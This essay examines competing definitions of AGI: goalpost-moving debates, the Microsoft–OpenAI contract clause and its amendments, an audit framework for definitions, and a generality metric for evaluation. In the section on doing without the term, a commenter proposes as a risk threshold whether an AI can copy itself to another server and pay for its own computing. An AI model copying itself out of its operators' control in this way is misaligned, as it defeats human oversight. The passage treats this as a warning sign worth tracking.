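The LessWrong post *AGI is Here* was more explicit in February. Its writer listed four abilities: to think, to plan, to achieve goals and to attempt most tasks that a human can. He called the new models "minimum viable AGI", meaning just general enough to deserve the label. Some readers replied that the models still did much worse outside programming. Another wanted a stricter rule, under which a system is still narrow AI if a typical human can do even one computer task that it can't. That rule is clear, but one odd gap would disqualify a system no matter how broad its other abilities were.

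### Moving the goalposts

Each side accuses the other of changing the standard to suit the result. Defenders of AI can cite Hofstadter, who predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would be generally intelligent, not just a chess program. In 1996, after Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, he said he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. ARC Prize has also replaced its benchmark twice, in 2025 and 2026, as AI systems improved.

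Critics can point to changes in the other direction. OpenAI's 2018 charter described AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, mentioned a definition that required only "a significant amount of the work in the world", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI or human-level AI is not a super useful term* (2025). He offered it as one of several definitions in use and saw problems with it, so this doesn't prove that OpenAI had lowered its standard. But a system could easily qualify as AGI under one of these definitions and not the other.

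Emily Bender and Alex Hanna called Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's case a maze of hype and moving goalposts in an October 2023 episode of their podcast, *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*. A milder version of this charge could be made against *AGI is Here*. Its four criteria are what the writer thinks he would probably have said in 2018, but he wrote them down in 2026, after using the models that he believed met them. He also admitted that these models weren't AGI "the way we expected it".

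People sometimes have good reason to change a standard. Hofstadter's prediction depended on a link between chess and general intelligence, which Deep Blue showed doesn't hold for machines. That reason applies to any chess program, whoever built it. Rejecting a test only because a machine passed it would be moving the goalposts, and so would adopting one because a favoured machine can pass it.

Dates and records help outsiders tell the difference. Aguilera Briones credits Chollet's group with openly announcing its change from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 and applying it only to future results. Even so, scores on the two versions can't be compared directly. A bet such as Marcus and Brundage's is a stronger safeguard because neither side can change the tasks alone.

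### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

*Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (Marcus, 2023) recounts that in September 2023 Altman announced, perhaps as a joke, that OpenAI had achieved AGI internally, then withdrew the claim within hours. A formal declaration by OpenAI's board would have been more serious, because Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in return for rights only to the technology OpenAI developed before AGI. The board was to decide when OpenAI had achieved it.

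The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, since doing so could have kept its most valuable technology from Microsoft, and gave Microsoft a reason to want the declaration delayed. In December 2024 The Information reported that the companies had also agreed to count AGI as reached when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its early investors.

A profit threshold is hard to defend as an account of general intelligence. A company could earn $100 billion from a very good but narrow system, and a generally intelligent system that its makers gave away might earn nothing. But profits are easier to check than understanding, so the test had an obvious advantage over the charter's definition for two companies that wanted to know when a licence would end.

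In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would now have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last until 2032, including those developed after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed AGI or in 2030, whichever came first, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. The announcement didn't name the panel's members or give them a definition to apply, so it remained unclear what would count as AGI.

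Another amendment in April 2026 made less depend on the panel. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of OpenAI's technological progress. The companies can enforce these terms even if they never agree on what AGI is.

### Auditing the definitions

As with contracts, a definition of AGI can favour somebody if governments base regulations on it or investors value a company by how close it seems to meeting it. Earlier critics, on whom Aguilera Briones draws, argued that definitions of intelligence contain undeclared values. Defining AGI by economically valuable work, for instance, gives no weight to abilities that nobody pays for, such as comforting a friend. The resulting number can look like a neutral measurement even though someone had to decide what to count.

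Aguilera Briones' framework, published in June 2026, is meant to expose such decisions. It rates definitions on whether they provide a clear test, require breadth, state a position on autonomy, specify whom or what to compare the system with, and keep a stable meaning. The ratings measure how well a definition would work as a public standard, not whether it is true.

| What the definition counts | Clear test | Breadth | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability |
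|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better results than humans on tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replacing human work | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Position on DeepMind's levels | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matching an adult across a battery | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learning new skills efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

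A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. The audit is not scored, because a company's financial interest in a definition doesn't make the definition wrong. It would have drawn attention to the role of OpenAI's board in the original agreement with Microsoft, however good the definition was.

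Aguilera Briones then tried the framework on the claim that current AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Only the first kind of definition could support the claim, and only with a favourable choice of tasks. The economic definition couldn't settle it without evidence that AI had replaced enough human work. The systems ranked as "Emerging" on DeepMind's levels, and the last two kinds of definition didn't support the claim either. The results differ mainly because "outperforms a well-educated adult" can mean doing better on some tasks or across the whole range of human abilities.

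These verdicts weaken the *Nature* comment less than they may appear to. Aguilera Briones constructed both the claim, which is based on a common line of argument, and the first definition, which requires no particular breadth. The four scholars require breadth and say explicitly that autonomy isn't necessary. The evidence comes from 2024 and 2025, before the large gains on Chollet's benchmarks. Aguilera Briones acknowledges that independent raters might reach different results, since one person chose the definitions and gave all the ratings.

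A more lasting point is that how good a definition is depends on its purpose. The framework is for deciding publicly whether AGI has arrived, which requires clear rules and protection against interested parties. People who only want a shared vocabulary can tolerate more vagueness. A forecaster needs a definition that tracks measurable trends. A regulator who wants an early warning should accept some false alarms, which would be unacceptable in a test that ended a contract.

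For each of these purposes some definitions are better than others, even if none is best for all of them. Aguilera Briones adds that the people a definition affects should have a say in choosing it. A country can build its own data centres and still regulate AI by a threshold set by a foreign company. The country may have good reasons to adopt that threshold, but it should be able to check, contest and abandon it.

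### Doing without the term

Altman told CNBC in August 2025 that AGI was "not a super useful term", because companies and individuals defined it in so many ways. The remark suited his company, which has a large stake in the term, but others with different interests agree. Toner thinks the term was more useful in the past, when any system that fitted it was far away. People in the LessWrong discussion of *The term AGI is almost useless at this point* favour more specific descriptions, which are easier to prove wrong. Anyone who means only that future AI will be far more capable than today's can say that without using the term.

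AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* goes further, arguing that a declaration of AGI is "not an actionable event". On this view, nothing changes suddenly when a system crosses a threshold, because businesses still have to find uses for it and build whatever else those uses require. This seems right about AGI's economic effects. The original AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft was an exception, because it made a declaration actionable.

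A commenter on *AGI is Here* reports another way to think about an undefined threshold, from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. When friends climbing a mountain walk gradually into a cloud, the exact step at which they entered it matters less than the fact that they can no longer see and may need to rope themselves together. On this view, people should ask which precautions a system's abilities call for. Another commenter suggests separate thresholds, such as whether an AI can copy itself to another server and earn enough to pay for its computing, or whether it can replace a junior AI researcher. Each would matter for its own reasons, and a system could reach one without the others.

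Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* applies a similarly practical test, which is whether an employer would prefer the AI to a person for almost any job. He thought the models of early 2026 clearly failed this test. Some people told him that the models were already intelligent enough and only needed better software around them. He replied that the models themselves still lacked some of the necessary skills, and that AGI would not exist until someone had built that software.

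#### Measuring generality

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue in *On the Measure of a Model* that AI evaluation should keep the idea of generality and drop that of intelligence. They found that the models with the highest scores on ARC-AGI weren't necessarily the best at practical tasks or the ones that users preferred on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. They conclude that evaluators should measure how widely and reliably a model performs, without assuming that there is a hidden property called intelligence or that a fixed list of tasks reveals it.

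Their basic measure is a model's average performance over tasks drawn from some range, with common tasks counting for more. They also measure how its success changes as tasks get harder:

spread² = ∫ (h − average h)² × ψ(h) dh

generality = 1 ÷ spread

Here h is a task's difficulty and ψ(h) is the model's success rate at that difficulty. The average difficulty gives more weight to levels where the model succeeds. A model that solves nearly all tasks up to some difficulty and few beyond it has a smaller spread than one with the same number of successes scattered among easy and hard tasks. The measure can therefore show uneven performance that a simple average would miss.

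A generality score can't replace a measure of ability, however. Suppose one model solves every task up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder, while another solves every task up to difficulty 2. The formula gives the first a generality of about 3.5 and the second about 1.2, although the second can do everything the first can and more. Evaluators would have to report both how far a model's abilities extend and how evenly they are spread.

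Dhar and colleagues also argue that testing more tasks gives a better guarantee of how a model will do on new ones. With 100 tasks instead of one, the possible error shrinks by a factor of about ten, the square root of 100. But the guarantee holds only if the new tasks come from the same range as the old ones. A hospital and a software company would choose different ranges of tasks, and they could rank the same models differently without either being wrong.
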